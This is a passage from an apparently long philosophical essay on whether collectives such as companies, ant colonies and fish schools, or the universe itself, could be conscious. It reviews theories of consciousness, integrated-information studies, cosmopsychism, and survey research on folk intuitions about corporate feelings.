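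Ant colonies seem less likely to meet the condition. A colony may send out more foragers when others return quickly with food. This response tracks the food, but does not obviously represent the colony's own perception of it. Similarly, a pond's algae respond to light without anything in the pond representing that response. If higher-order theories are right, a well-audited company may be a better candidate for consciousness than a colony that has lasted for twenty years. But these theories have trouble accounting for consciousness in animals and babies, who may not be able to represent their own experiences. Anyone who is sure that babies feel pain has a reason to reject the more demanding versions.

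Recurrent processing theory, which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed to explain vision, has a simpler condition for consciousness. Signals first travel from the eyes through a series of brain areas. Lamme thinks conscious seeing begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones and the areas influence each other.

If the theory covered any kind of feedback, it would apply to nearly everything. Head office queries a branch's sales figures and the branch revises them. In the pond, more water fleas mean fewer algae, which then means fewer water fleas. Even a thermostat affects the temperature it responds to. If the theory covers only feedback between sensory areas of a brain, none of these examples counts. Supporters would need to explain what is special about feedback in vision before anyone could apply the theory to a group.

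### Whether the theories apply only to brains

Some neuroscientific accounts identify consciousness with activity in particular brain regions or kinds of cell, so they exclude groups from the start. Workspace and higher-order theories are usually more flexible. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, mentions a 2017 article in which Stanislas Dehaene, the leading supporter of workspace theory, argued with two colleagues that a self-driving car could be conscious after a few changes. One of them, Hakwan Lau, defends a higher-order theory. A theorist who accepts that a car could be conscious can hardly exclude a company merely because it has no neurons of its own.

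But a condition that separates conscious from unconscious states in people may not be enough to make other things conscious. Schwitzgebel lists ten features that could be essential to consciousness, and argues that we can't find out which of them are by introspection or by analyzing the concept. One is unity, which means that a subject's experiences at a given moment are parts of a single larger experience. If unity is essential, the jam company's workspace may not be enough, because the departments could all use the news about the glass without anything bringing their responses together.

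The main recent experiment does not help much with this problem. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of integrated information theory and workspace theory, published a joint test of the two theories in *Nature*. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at images. Each theory fitted some of the results but not others. Integrated information theory had predicted lasting synchrony within the back of the cortex, which the researchers did not find. Workspace theory had predicted a burst of activity when an image disappeared, which was mostly missing. Even a clear victory for one theory would have shown only that it was the better account of human vision, and we would still need a reason to extend it to companies.

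### The Ant Colony Test

Friedman and Søvik propose using ant colonies to test theories of consciousness. They compare a theory to a weighing scale, which we have to test on something of known weight before we can trust it to weigh other things. In their Ant Colony Test, they ask whether a theory predicts or allows consciousness in a colony. They do not take a position on whether colonies are conscious.

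Friedman and Søvik test several theories of consciousness against ant colonies, including one from Andrew Barron and Colin Klein, who argue that insects have experience because their brains combine information into a picture of the world from the insect's own position. Barron and Klein say that box jellyfish don't have experience because their nervous systems are too decentralized to form such a picture. Friedman and Søvik reply that a colony uses the land around its nest efficiently although no single ant knows the whole layout, and that spatial illusions can fool colonies. They ask why the information has to come together in one place.

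A bee colony may also fail to meet Barron and Klein's conditions for subjective experience. They think an animal's picture of the world has to keep track of the animal's own movement. When a bee turns left, the scene sweeps to the right, and the bee has to allow for this. A colony that stays in one nest doesn't move, even though its workers do, so it has no movement of its own to track.

Some theorists link consciousness to brain rhythms. Colonies have rhythms too, ranging from bursts of activity that last seconds to yearly cycles. Friedman and Søvik argue that anyone who treats the brain's rhythms as a sign of consciousness must explain why a colony's slower ones are not. One answer is that synchrony is not a reliable sign of consciousness even in people. List notes that people lose consciousness during generalized seizures, when brain activity is intense and synchronous.

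Friedman and Søvik also suggest an experiment on emotion. Researchers have trained animals to expect a reward after one signal and something unpleasant after another, and then presented a signal in between. Agitated honeybees are more likely to react to the ambiguous signal as if something unpleasant will follow, as an anxious person might. Nobody had tried this with a whole colony when they wrote, but they suggest shaking a nest to see whether the colony then sends out fewer foragers in response to an ambiguous signal. They argue that it would be inconsistent to accept such a result as evidence of feeling in a bee and dismiss it in a colony.

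A single neuron is presumably not pessimistic, so the moods of its neurons cannot explain a bee's pessimism. A shaken ant, however, might be pessimistic, and a thousand such ants staying at home would be enough to explain why the colony forages less. It would be more telling if a colony became cautious although its workers, tested individually, did not.

If principles should be tested on clear cases, as List proposes, the Ant Colony Test cannot show which theories are true, because it is unclear whether a colony is conscious. The test is more useful for finding vague conditions, such as Barron and Klein's requirement of centralization. Biologists can also divide or drug a colony with fewer ethical worries than a brain would raise.

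In *Is the Ant Colony a Conscious Organism?*, Fonseca starts from Nagel's definition of consciousness and suggests that a colony could have subjective experience if it counts as an organism. But showing that a colony is an organism would not show that it feels anything, and the same is true of showing that a city is alive.

### Markov blankets

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle holds, roughly, that anything that lasts in a changing world behaves as if it were predicting what will happen to it and acting to avoid surprises. The principle is much broader than a theory of consciousness, but Friston and others have used it to say which systems are sentient.

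To apply the principle, we need to separate a system from its surroundings, and Friston does this with a Markov blanket. This is a set of variables that screens off the inside from the outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside tells us nothing more about the inside:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket).

Suppose a woman works in a room without windows and can tell whether it is raining only from a colleague's umbrella. If we know that the umbrella is wet, looking at the sky will not help us predict whether she will put on her raincoat. The umbrella is a Markov blanket between the weather and her decision. A cell's membrane is similar, since events outside affect the chemistry inside only through the membrane.

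We can draw a Markov blanket round almost anything. In a model where each variable directly affects only a few others, we can pick any group of variables and find its blanket. The blanket consists of whatever directly affects the group, whatever the group directly affects, and the other direct influences on those effects. The jam company has a blanket, and so do its export office and an arbitrary collection such as three water fleas and a lily pad. The blanket's location can also change if we add or remove variables. Finding a statistical boundary round the Earth, as some supporters of Gaia have tried to do, is therefore much less impressive than finding a membrane.

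In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the term "Markov blanket" is now used for two different things. A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a feature of a statistical model and a convenient tool for making inferences. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and its environment. They argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets does not establish Friston blankets without further philosophical assumptions. This seems right, since the umbrella separates the woman from the weather in our model but is not part of her body.

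Friston does not claim that everything with a blanket is conscious. As Friedman and Søvik describe his view, a self-aware system must also plan far ahead, consider what would happen if things were different, and distinguish events it caused from events it did not. Friedman and Søvik think ant colonies may qualify, because colonies prepare for future seasons and adjust to rival colonies nearby. Friston has said that colonies plan for the long term but that it is unclear whether they consider alternatives. Natural selection could have produced ants that store seeds every autumn even if nothing in the colony compares a full store with an empty one.

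The jam company meets these conditions more easily. Its budget includes a forecast for a bad strawberry harvest, and its accounts separate a fall in sales after its own price rise from a fall that hit every jam maker. But the thoughts of the people involved are enough to explain the company's planning, as with Congress's resolution about apple pie.

### Measuring integration in people and fish

A few researchers have tried to measure integration in real groups. They could not use the full theoretical measure, Φ, on large groups, so some used approximations from Barrett and Seth's *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data* (2011). These estimate Φ from recordings of what a system does, without a complete model of how it works.

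Engel and Malone first studied 68 groups of four people. Each group did a range of tasks, such as thinking of uses for a brick and copying text into a shared document, and received a "collective intelligence" score based on its results. Some groups talked face to face while microphones recorded who was speaking in each fifth of a second, and others used text chat. Engel and Malone gave each person a 1 when active and a 0 otherwise, then calculated Φ from the resulting sequence. Groups with a higher Φ tended to have higher scores. The correlation was 0.37, which means that Φ accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in scores between groups.

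They also studied the editing histories of 999 Wikipedia articles. Better articles tended to have editors with a higher Φ, even after allowing for how many editors there were and how often they edited. Checking every division was practical only for articles with up to 14 editors, so they used a shortcut that treats each editor as a separate part. Where they could compare the two methods, the results correlated at 0.83. They also found that Φ rose over six years in samples of internet traffic. The calculation for the internet data at first gave impossible values, or none, in 67 per cent of cases, so they removed the computers whose activity varied least and tried again.

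Engel and Malone recorded who was speaking but not what they said, so four people solving a puzzle and four people reading aloud from a play could get the same Φ. They also observed patterns without intervening, so they could not tell whether one person's speech influenced another's. If a chairman always calls on Maria after Tom, her turns will follow his even if she never listens to him. Engel and Malone treat Φ as a possible measure of collaboration and do not claim that their groups were conscious.

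Niizato, Sakamoto and colleagues (2020), in *Finding continuity and discontinuity in fish schools via integrated information theory*, applied the 2014 version of the theory to ayu, a small Japanese fish. They analysed 13 recordings of two to five fish swimming for 10 to 15 minutes. They counted a fish as "on" when it was turning fast enough and another fish was close enough and within its field of view. They tried many settings for each limit. In the results below, any turning speed counted.

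| Fish in the school | Average Φ with all-round vision | Average Φ with a 36-degree blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.176 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.112 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.124 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.391 | 1.470 |

Assuming that the fish had a blind spot, rather than all-round vision, lowered Φ in schools of two or three but raised it in schools of four or five. The researchers connect this change with leadership because, under the blind-spot assumption, when only one fish in a larger school was "off", it was usually the one at the front. Simpler measures of shared information did not show the same change. In a follow-up on the same species, *Four-Types of IIT-Induced Group Integrity of Plecoglossus altivelis* (2020), Niizato, Sakamoto and colleagues varied the time step from about 1/24 of a second to one second and treated Φ as a measure of the school's "group integrity".

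As a check, the researchers in the first study also simulated fish that ignored one another completely, expecting a Φ of zero. Instead, Φ was above zero and rose with the number of fish. They suspect that the group size, the tank walls and the on-off coding were partly responsible. Two fish that happen to be close now will probably still be close a twentieth of a second later, so their states can seem to depend on each other even when neither fish reacts to the other. A positive Φ in a real school is therefore weak evidence that the fish form an integrated whole.

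Even a supporter of integrated information theory could not conclude from these studies that a team or a school was conscious. Exclusion requires comparing the group with its members' brains, and both research groups represented each member as a single unit that was either on or off, so they could not make that comparison. To someone who rejects the theory, a reliable high value would show only that the members affected one another in varied ways. That might help a manager choose between two teams, but it would be no more a sign of experience than a high score on the brick task.

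## The universe as a conscious subject

### Whether the universe produces itself

If "the universe" means everything physical that exists, then, unlike a cell, it has no surroundings to be separate from. The edge of the observable universe, about 45 billion light years away in every direction, is only a limit on how far away something can be and still have its light reach us. No physical barrier there encloses anything, and an astronomer in a distant galaxy would have a different edge.

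The universe also does little to replace its parts. Most of its hydrogen dates from shortly after the Big Bang. Stars are the best example of the universe producing its own parts. They turn hydrogen into heavier elements, and when some of them explode, the debris mixes with gas that later collapses into new stars. But the universe does not depend on this cycle as a cell depends on its metabolism, since it would still exist if every star burned out.

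If the universe must produce itself because nothing else exists to produce what is in it, then a universe containing only two drifting pebbles must also produce itself.

A more serious reply is that the universe organizes itself. Gravity has drawn galaxies into clusters and long filaments separated by nearly empty spaces. Vazza and Feletti's *The Quantitative Comparison Between the Neuronal Network and the Cosmic Web* (2020) describes this "cosmic web" as a case of self-organization. But gravity, like convection, moves matter without making it. The physicist Lee Smolin has also proposed that black holes give rise to new universes. If he is right, our universe may have come from an earlier one, but that would be reproduction rather than self-production.

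So premise (1) of the argument from self-production, that the whole is autopoietic, is false for the universe. Philosophers who think the universe has experience use a different argument.

### How small subjects could make a large one

The argument for a conscious universe starts from human experience. The philosopher Galen Strawson holds that experience could not arise from wholly non-experiential matter, just as space could not arise from something non-spatial. Panpsychists avoid this problem by supposing that experience was there from the start, usually in the smallest physical things.

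Panpsychists then face the combination problem, which Chalmers describes in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism* as the question of how the experiences of things like quarks and photons combine to yield human experience. He divides it into three parts: how small subjects together form one large subject, how a few simple qualities produce everything from the smell of tar to the sound of an oboe, and how the fine-grained structure of billions of particles gives rise to the smooth appearance of a white wall.

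Many philosophers think the problem about subjects is the hardest. Sam Coleman imagines one subject that sees only red and another that sees only blue. If they merge, the new subject sees both colours and nobody sees only red or only blue any more, so it is hard to see how the original points of view could be parts of the new one. The Conscious Entities blog post *Cosmopsychism and the Blobject* (2015) questions whether the parts have to survive. A panpsychist could accept that they don't, but would then have to say that particles lose their experience when they become part of a brain.

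### Starting with the whole

Cosmopsychists start with the experience of the universe and try to derive human experience from it. This approach is more plausible if wholes can be more basic than their parts, as they sometimes seem to be. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer points out that a heap of sand depends on its grains, but a semicircle seems to depend on the circle it belongs to. He thinks the universe, like the circle, is more basic than its parts.

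Nagasawa and Wager, in *Panpsychism and Priority Cosmopsychism*, defend the view by comparing it with panpsychism. In condensed form, they argue:

- Experience cannot arise from something that is fundamentally non-experiential.
- Panpsychists therefore attribute experience, or some simpler precursor of it, to the smallest physical things. One could attribute it to the universe as a whole instead.
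- Panpsychism fails if there are no smallest things, and it faces the combination problem.
- Neither difficulty arises for a view that starts with the universe.
- So the view that starts with the universe is the more attractive of the two.

Nobody has shown that matter is infinitely divisible, so that possibility is a weak objection to panpsychism. The combination problem is a more serious objection. Nagasawa and Wager compare an experience to a perfectly smooth painting, which could not be made of dots but could be part of a larger smooth painting.

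Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that cosmopsychism is better than panpsychism, and a materialist would reject both. Nagasawa and Wager also allow that the universe may feel nothing and have only the precursor of experience, and they do not assume that it is a subject.

Philip Goff goes further. One version of his argument runs roughly as follows:

- The physical facts about a brain do not guarantee that its owner has experience, since we can coherently imagine a physical duplicate without any.
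- The universe as a whole is more fundamental than the things in it.
- A unified experience can include aspects that depend on the whole, as the hue and brightness of an orange patch depend on the experience of that patch.
- So human experiences could be aspects of the experience of the universe.

A column on Noozhawk cites quantum entanglement to support the claim that the universe is a conscious subject. When two particles are entangled, the state of each one separately does not fix the state of the pair. This is a reason to doubt that physics can always describe a whole by describing its parts, but not to think that the whole feels anything, since physicists can entangle two photons without anyone supposing that the pair has become a subject.

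According to Closer To Truth, Goff concluded in 2023 that the universe is a conscious mind "with purposes of its own". His main evidence is that physical constants fall within the narrow ranges that allow life. But there may be many universes with different constants, or a deeper law may fix the constants. Even if they need a special explanation, the universe could be inclined towards life without having experiences.

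Itay Shani's version is a set of postulates, which Conscious Entities summarizes. The main ones are:

- The universe as a whole is conscious, and it is the only fundamental thing.
- Experience is its concealed side, and the physical world is its revealed side.
- It resembles an ocean in which waves and whirlpools form and last for a time.
- Individual subjects depend on such whirlpools and never fully separate from the ocean.

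Cosmopsychism starts from the premise that the universe is conscious, so the case for that premise depends on how well the whole theory explains human experience. The idea of cosmic consciousness is much older than the theory. In *Cosmopsychism and Non-Śankaran Traditions of Hindu Non-dualism*, Shani describes it as a staple of Hindu philosophy since the time of the Upanishads.

### How one subject could become many

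Cosmopsychists have to explain how one subject gives rise to many. Nagasawa and Wager call this the derivation problem, and others call it the decombination problem. Suppose Rosa is terrified of a dog, while its owner, Jim, is amused because he knows it has no teeth. If the universe has both experiences together, its terror comes with the knowledge that the dog is harmless. Rosa lacks that knowledge, so it is hard to see how her terror could simply be part of the larger experience.

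Conscious Entities makes the same point by reversing Coleman's example. If someone who sees red and blue splits into one subject who sees only red and another who sees only blue, the original point of view no longer exists. Shani replied in the comments that this problem does not arise in his framework.

Nagasawa and Wager answer that we can divide an ordinary experience into segments, such as the left and right halves of a person's visual field. But the left half is not a second person who sees only the left. They also adapt Schaffer's suggestions for how one basic thing can vary from place to place, so that the universe might have redness in one place and blueness in another. This explains variety within a single experience but not how there could be separate subjects, since a carpet that is red in one place and blue in another is still one carpet. *A Blueprint for Cosmopsychism*, a paper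 in the thesis *Panpsychism and Cosmopsychism*, accepts that derivation is a serious problem.

Nagasawa and Wager report another answer from Freya Mathews, who thinks the cosmic subject may feel the effects of smaller subjects without experiencing how they feel to themselves. The universe could then be affected by Rosa's terror without feeling it, much as a person can be affected by an unconscious worry. This removes the conflict with Jim's amusement, but if the terror is not part of the cosmic experience, Mathews needs another explanation of where it comes from.

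Goff has also developed a hybrid view, on which human subjects are new but the qualities they experience derive from the universe. This view doesn't have to explain Rosa as a part of a larger subject. But, at least for subjects, it brings back the kind of emergence that panpsychism was attractive for avoiding.

*Beyond Combination*, by Shani and Joachim Keppler, gives the most detailed answer. They deny that human experiences are pieces of a cosmic experience. Their theory draws on stochastic electrodynamics, a nonstandard approach to quantum physics. This approach gives a central role to the zero-point field, a background of electromagnetic activity that fills all space. The waves in this field are normally out of step, but a suitable physical system resonates with some of them and brings them into step. Shani and Keppler propose that each resulting pattern goes with a particular conscious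 state.

On this account, the field contains every shade of experience only potentially, so the universe does not feel Rosa's terror before she does. Its own consciousness is "pure", with no point of view and no ordinary thoughts or sensations, so nothing in it conflicts with Jim's amusement.

This avoids the division of one ordinary mind into many, but it makes the cosmic consciousness less useful as an explanation. In Shani and Keppler's theory, a terror is only a possibility until waves fall into step, unlike a song that a station is already playing before a radio picks it up. Shani and Keppler still have to explain why falling into step should make the terror actual, and this looks much like the question materialists face about neurons.

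It is also unclear whether a consciousness without a point of view belongs to a subject. Shani and Keppler say a bare sense of presence remains. *Beyond Cosmopsychism and the Great I Am*, by Miri Albahari, argues that cosmopsychism has serious problems and instead grounds the world in a universal consciousness that forms the background to our own.

### Kastrup's idealism

Bernardo Kastrup is an idealist, meaning he takes mind rather than matter to be fundamental. In *The Universe in Consciousness*, he argues that no fact about the basic entities of physics implies a fact about experience. For instance, physics describes electric charge by how charged particles behave differently from others, and we cannot deduce how coffee tastes from such differences.

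His view of individual minds runs roughly as follows:

- There is one universal consciousness, and the physical world is how its activity appears to us.
- Parts of a mind can become dissociated, or cut off, from the rest.
- Living organisms are what the dissociated parts of the universal mind look like from outside.
- So organisms have private inner lives, while rocks and other inanimate objects do not.

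In a comment on Conscious Entities, Kastrup puts this in terms of Shani's ocean. Living things are whirlpools, and inanimate objects are only ripples.

Dissociation gives cosmopsychists a possible model of how one mind could divide into several. In dissociative identity disorder, a person seems to have several identities, some of which may not remember what the others did. But it is disputed whether these identities are separate subjects who have experiences at the same time, and they all depend on one brain. The disorder therefore doesn't show that a mind without a brain could divide.

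The link between dissociation and life also needs support. All the private minds we know about belong to animals with nervous systems, so the evidence fits equally well with the view that only animals are dissociated parts of the universal mind. Life has a different role in Kastrup's view than in Seth's biological naturalism. Kastrup thinks the universe is conscious without being an organism, and that organisms are only the places where its consciousness becomes private.

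On this view, computers are among the ripples. In *AI won't be conscious, and here is why*, Kastrup argues against conscious machines without relying much on idealism. He points out that a brain is moist, made largely of carbon compounds and dependent on metabolism, while a computer is dry and moves charges through silicon. The two seem alike only if we ignore these differences and compare abstract patterns of information.

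The philosopher Susan Schneider had replied in a debate that aeroplanes fly although they are unlike birds. Kastrup accepts that consciousness in silicon is logically possible, but he thinks we have no good reason to believe in it. He argues that advanced AI runs on the same kind of hardware as ordinary computers, so anyone who attributes consciousness to one should attribute it to the other. Water, pipes and valves could in principle do everything a computer does. A house's plumbing does the work of about five to ten transistors, and he sees no reason why adding more pipes should produce an inner life.

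Kastrup is right that complexity alone doesn't explain experience, but organization may still make a difference. A brain under deep anaesthesia is made of almost exactly the same material as it was an hour before, and differs mainly in its activity. If patterns of activity matter in brains, he needs a further reason to dismiss them in computers. His idealism could provide one, but only if he can show that private minds must look like living bodies.

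### Galaxies and neurons

Pictures of the cosmic web look much like pictures of brain tissue. Vazza, an astrophysicist, and Feletti, a neurosurgeon, tried to measure the likeness. They compared thin slices of human cerebral cortex and cerebellum, obtained during operations on tumours, with twelve slices from a computer simulation of the cosmic web.

They first calculated how much of the unevenness in each image came from features of each size. The closest match was between the cerebellum, at scales from 0.01 to 1.6 millimetres, and dark matter, at scales from about 3 million to 300 million light years. Images of clouds, tree branches and turbulent water gave different results.

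Vazza and Feletti chose how to line up the two scales after a preliminary comparison, which made a match easier to find. They also note that two patterns with quite different shapes can give the same result on this measure.

They therefore also compared the images as networks. They treated the brightest spots as nodes and connected any two within 0.016 millimetres of each other in the brain, or within about 4 million light years in the simulation. Nodes had about four connections on average in the cosmic slices, two to four in the cerebellum and five in the cortex. In all three, a node's neighbours were much more likely to be connected to each other than in a random network.

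But these connections are not the brain's real ones. A neuron can signal a distant cell but not the one beside it, so a network based on closeness leaves out much of what makes a brain work. Vazza and Feletti acknowledge this.

Vazza and Feletti also estimate that the brain can store about 2.5 petabytes of information, and that describing the structure of the observable universe would take about 4.3 petabytes. The first figure is a storage capacity, while the second is the length of a description. A detailed description of a sand dune might fill a hard disk, but the dune does not remember anything. The brain figure is also doubtful. They start from 4.7 bits per neuron, which comes to about 4 × 10¹¹ bits for 86 billion neurons, but their total is 2 × 10¹⁶ bits, about fifty thousand times more. They may have meant 4.7 bits per synapse, since each neuron has thousands of synapses.

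In the University of Bologna's *Does the human brain resemble the Universe?*, Feletti suggests that similar physical principles probably shape the brain's network of neurons and the cosmic web of galaxies. Even if they do, that would not show that the two networks do similar things. The study used dead brain tissue, preserved in formalin and embedded in paraffin. Because this tissue was not conscious, a structural match with it cannot show that the cosmic web is conscious. The closest match was with the cerebellum, which does not seem to produce consciousness even in a living brain.

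### The speed of light

A brain also needs to send signals quickly. *Maybe the Universe Thinks. Hear Me Out* (Hossenfelder, 2022) compares signals in the brain with possible signals between galaxies. A neuron sends about 5 to 50 signals a second, and each crosses the brain in a fraction of a second. The observable universe is about 90 billion light years across. Nothing travels faster than light, so even a signal to a neighbouring group of galaxies would take about 11 million years.

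The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so there has been time for roughly

13.8 billion ÷ 11 million ≈ 1,250

such signals in a row. Hossenfelder puts the figure at about 1,000, which she compares to three minutes of activity in a brain without its long-distance connections. The expansion of the universe is also accelerating, so distant galaxies are becoming harder to reach.

If experience requires a high degree of integration, as integrated information theory holds, the universe as a whole is a very poor candidate. Most of its regions have never exchanged signals with one another, and it has not existed long enough to make up for its slowness. Slowness alone need not rule out a mind, as Schwitzgebel's planet-sized aliens suggest.

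Hossenfelder mentions a possible way round the limit. Some physicists have speculated that space contains tiny hidden connections between distant places, perhaps as many as 10³⁶⁰. But she says there is no evidence that they exist, or that they would let the universe think if they did.

Cosmopsychists can reply that the consciousness of the universe is fundamental, so it does not depend on signals or any other exchange of information. This is a fair reply to the objection about light. But anyone who makes it can no longer use the resemblance between galaxies and neurons as evidence, since that resemblance would matter only if consciousness depended on a brain-like structure.

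### What the theories predict

Nagasawa and Wager accept that the universe shows no sign of consciousness and that there is no definitive test for it. They suggest that the universe, unlike the human body, may not be built to behave in accordance with its experiences. They add that panpsychists have the same problem with particles, and that there is no definitive test for consciousness in animals either. But a dog's similarity to human beings is some evidence that it is conscious. There is no comparable evidence for the universe, and their theory does not predict any.

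Kastrup's view implies that a computer will never have a private inner life, however well it imitates one. No one can check this, and a machine's conversation could not settle it, because Kastrup would expect an unconscious machine to be capable of saying the same things as a conscious one.

Shani and Keppler come closest to a testable theory. They hold that a system is conscious only if it forms stable patterns with the zero-point field, so researchers could look for such patterns in people who are awake and see whether they disappear under anaesthesia. If wakeful brains did not interact with the field in this way, the theory would be wrong. Shani and Keppler cite evidence that conscious brain activity is highly coordinated, but other theories also predict this. If researchers found the patterns, they would learn something about brains, but the claim that the field itself is conscious would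 remain a postulate.

Marshall suggests other ways to investigate what the universe experiences, including extrapolation from human experience, the mathematics of physics, and mystical experiences in which people seem to perceive the deeper nature of things. Mystics in many traditions have reported a sense of unity with everything, and Shani and Keppler refer to similar reports from deep meditation. These reports may agree because human brains are alike and similar practices affect them in similar ways. People could therefore have the same feeling of unity even if the universe had no experience of its own.

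## What evidence exists and what would count as evidence

Researchers have measured integration in teams, simulated learning in ecosystems and compared the cosmic web with brain tissue, but none of them claimed in those studies to have found experience in a larger whole.

An observation supports the claim that a forest feels something only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. When a storm opens a gap in a forest, birches soon fill it because light reaches their seeds. This would happen whether or not the forest felt anything, so calling it healing doesn't show that the forest feels. The lack of any outward sign of feeling doesn't settle the matter either, since a forest with experience might have no way of showing it. The claim that forests feel is rarely specific enough to predict an observation that would support it.

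### Report, brain activity and behaviour

Healthy, awake adults can say what they feel, and nearly everyone agrees that they are conscious. *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024) reviews tests for beings that cannot report their feelings. In one, researchers ask an unresponsive patient to imagine playing tennis or walking through their home. The patient passes if their brain activity resembles that of healthy people who follow the same instruction.

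A company can also make statements and follow instructions, but it does so because its employees understand them. Bayne and colleagues warn that a test for consciousness can be reliable in one population and unreliable in another. They think following commands might be very good evidence of consciousness in people but poor evidence in some AI systems. It is also poor evidence in companies, because employees could carry out the commands even if the company itself had no experience.

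Tests of consciousness based on brain activity are hard to calibrate for systems without brains. Researchers can judge a patient's brain response to a magnetic pulse by comparing it with the responses of responsive people. They could try something similar on a company by planting a rumour in a branch office and recording how it spreads. But the score would mean little, because there are no companies already known to be conscious to compare it with.

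Researchers studying animals often look for behaviour that seems too flexible to be a reflex. Hermit crabs that receive small electric shocks leave a poor shell more readily than a good one, as if weighing the shock against the shell. Some animals rub or guard an injured body part. An animal that shows several such behaviours is more likely to feel pain, especially if a painkiller reduces them, though they don't prove that it does.

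Similar behaviour is easy to find in groups. A bakery chain may put up with losses at its shop in a famous square and close a suburban shop that loses less. It also repairs a shop after a fire. But the chain's finance director weighs the losses against the prestige, whereas presumably no single cell in a crab weighs shocks against the quality of a shell.

A honeybee colony that seals a crack in its hive with resin is a better candidate, because no bee needs to understand the damage to the hive as a whole. Still, each worker may only be responding to the gap in front of her. It is also unclear what would correspond to a painkiller. If researchers stopped the bees from exchanging signals and the repairs failed, this would show only that the repairs depend on signals.

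### A company that regrets

Suppose a ferry sinks and its owner, a large company, publishes a statement that reads "We deeply regret the loss of life." A press officer wrote the first draft after meeting the survivors. A lawyer removed the words "our mistake" because they might have increased the damages. The chairman added "deeply", and the board approved the text by seven votes to two. These facts explain every word, so we would expect the same statement whether or not the company felt anything.

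One might object that this argument proves too much. When a widow says she regrets letting her husband sail, her neurons can in principle explain every word, so her report would seem to be worthless as evidence too.

But the company's statement of regret, like Congress's resolution about apple pie, can be explained by its members' own states of mind. The press officer knows what regret is and may well feel it. The widow's neurons do not feel regret, so her statement cannot be explained in the same way.

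Each of us also knows of at least one case, our own, in which a report that neurons can explain accompanies an experience. Someone who stubs a toe and says "that hurts" has both the pain and the neural activity. Other people have similar bodies and learned the word in similar circumstances, so it is reasonable to believe them. Nobody has such a case to start from for companies. A chairman knows whether he feels regret, but his position doesn't let him feel any regret the company might have.

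The objection therefore doesn't apply to human reports, but only because we have independent reasons to connect them with experience. A philosopher who doubts that other people have minds can still question the inference from their own case to billions of others, but that doubt applies to everyone's reports and doesn't make the company's more credible.

A report would be more interesting if the members' own views did not explain it. Suppose the company's computers combine thousands of routine answers from staff and produce the warning "We have neglected the northern route", which no employee had thought before. The warning might express a judgement that belongs to the company and to none of its members. But List accepts that groups can make judgements, and he doubts that existing groups have much subjective experience. The warning would be evidence of experience only if a company without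 feelings would be unlikely to produce it.

### What people say about companies

Many people readily say that a company regrets something but find it odd to say that it feels regret. In a study published in 2008, which List cites, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked participants to rate sentences about an invented company, Acme Corporation, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, by Sytsma and Machery, reports average ratings from 5.2 to 6.6 for five sentences about states such as beliefs and intentions, and from 2.1 to 4.7 for five sentences about experiences, such as excruciating pain. In another comparison, "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" averaged 6.1 and "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" averaged 2.8.

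Participants did not seem to think that feeling requires a biological body. When Knobe and Prinz described a chair that a sorceress had enchanted to think, plan and complain, participants gave an average rating of 5.6 for whether it could feel happy or sad, compared with 1.8 for Acme. Knobe and Prinz suggested that people may specifically resist attributing feelings to things composed of other agents, which would be an everyday version of an anti-nesting principle.

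Sytsma and Machery propose a simpler explanation, that companies cannot do the things people associate with feelings. They surveyed 73 students at the University of Pittsburgh. The 22 who rated sentences about behaviour gave "Acme Corporation is building a new factory" an average of 6.7, but "Acme Corporation has insomnia" only 2.0. The other 51 gave "Acme Corporation is getting depressed" an average of 1.9. It may sound odd to call a company depressed because companies can't do things associated with depression, such as lying awake at night.

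They also noticed that "regrets its recent decision" includes something to regret, while "is feeling regret" does not. When they moved the object to the other phrase, "is feeling regret about its recent decision" averaged 3.9 and "Acme Corporation regrets" averaged 3.2. The difference was not statistically significant, and "regrets" sounds unfinished without an object, whatever the subject. The result shows that the original comparison was unfair, but not that people are willing to attribute feelings to companies.

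Arico (2010), in *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, made a fairer comparison. His statistics imply 61 participants, of whom 29 rated how natural sentences about groups sounded and 32 rated sentences about individuals. Some sentences used words such as "feeling", and some gave a context. For example, "McDonalds is feeling upset" became "McDonalds is feeling upset about the court's recent ruling". Using words such as "feeling" made no significant difference to the ratings. Adding a context made the sentences about groups sound more natural, but not those about individuals.

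Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian compared American participants with participants in Hong Kong, using pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they were about a person or a group. They replicated Knobe and Prinz's original effect and found a smaller gap between groups and individuals in Hong Kong than in the United States. The Hong Kong participants appear to have been university students who studied and answered in English, so they may not be typical even of Hong Kong. Still, the result makes it risky to treat the American reaction as common sense everywhere.

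It is also hard to know what people mean when they say that a company is upset. Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013), in *Thinking things and feeling things*, question whether people distinguish thoughts from feelings in the way Knobe and Prinz supposed. Reuter explains in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* that their participants tended to replace a group's name with a plural pronoun, whether the sentence was about a thought or a feeling, so they may have had the group's members in mind. But the experiments in *The Group Knobe Effect* suggest that people do attribute intentions and blame to groups as wholes.

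People also don't always use words for experience as philosophers do. Reuter describes a study in which about 70 per cent of participants said that a wounded soldier who felt nothing during a battle still had pain. In another, participants tended to agree that a simple robot saw red but not that it felt pain. So people who give a company a low rating for pain may not be judging whether it has any subjective experience.

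These attitudes can affect how people treat companies. In the four experiments in *Corporations are Cyborgs* (2015), participants saw companies as able to have intentions but unable to feel pain. They were angry at companies that behaved badly but did not sympathize with companies that were victims.

Even a perfectly designed survey would measure only what people think about groups. In a passage quoted in Soyo_Kim's *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States* (2025), Huebner and his colleagues say that a tendency to ascribe mental states to groups does not show that the ascriptions are correct. A reluctance to ascribe feelings to groups doesn't show that they have none, either.

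### Odds of 1 to 999

Suppose that someone thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the ferry company has experience. The odds in favour are then 1 to 999. A new observation changes them according to this rule:

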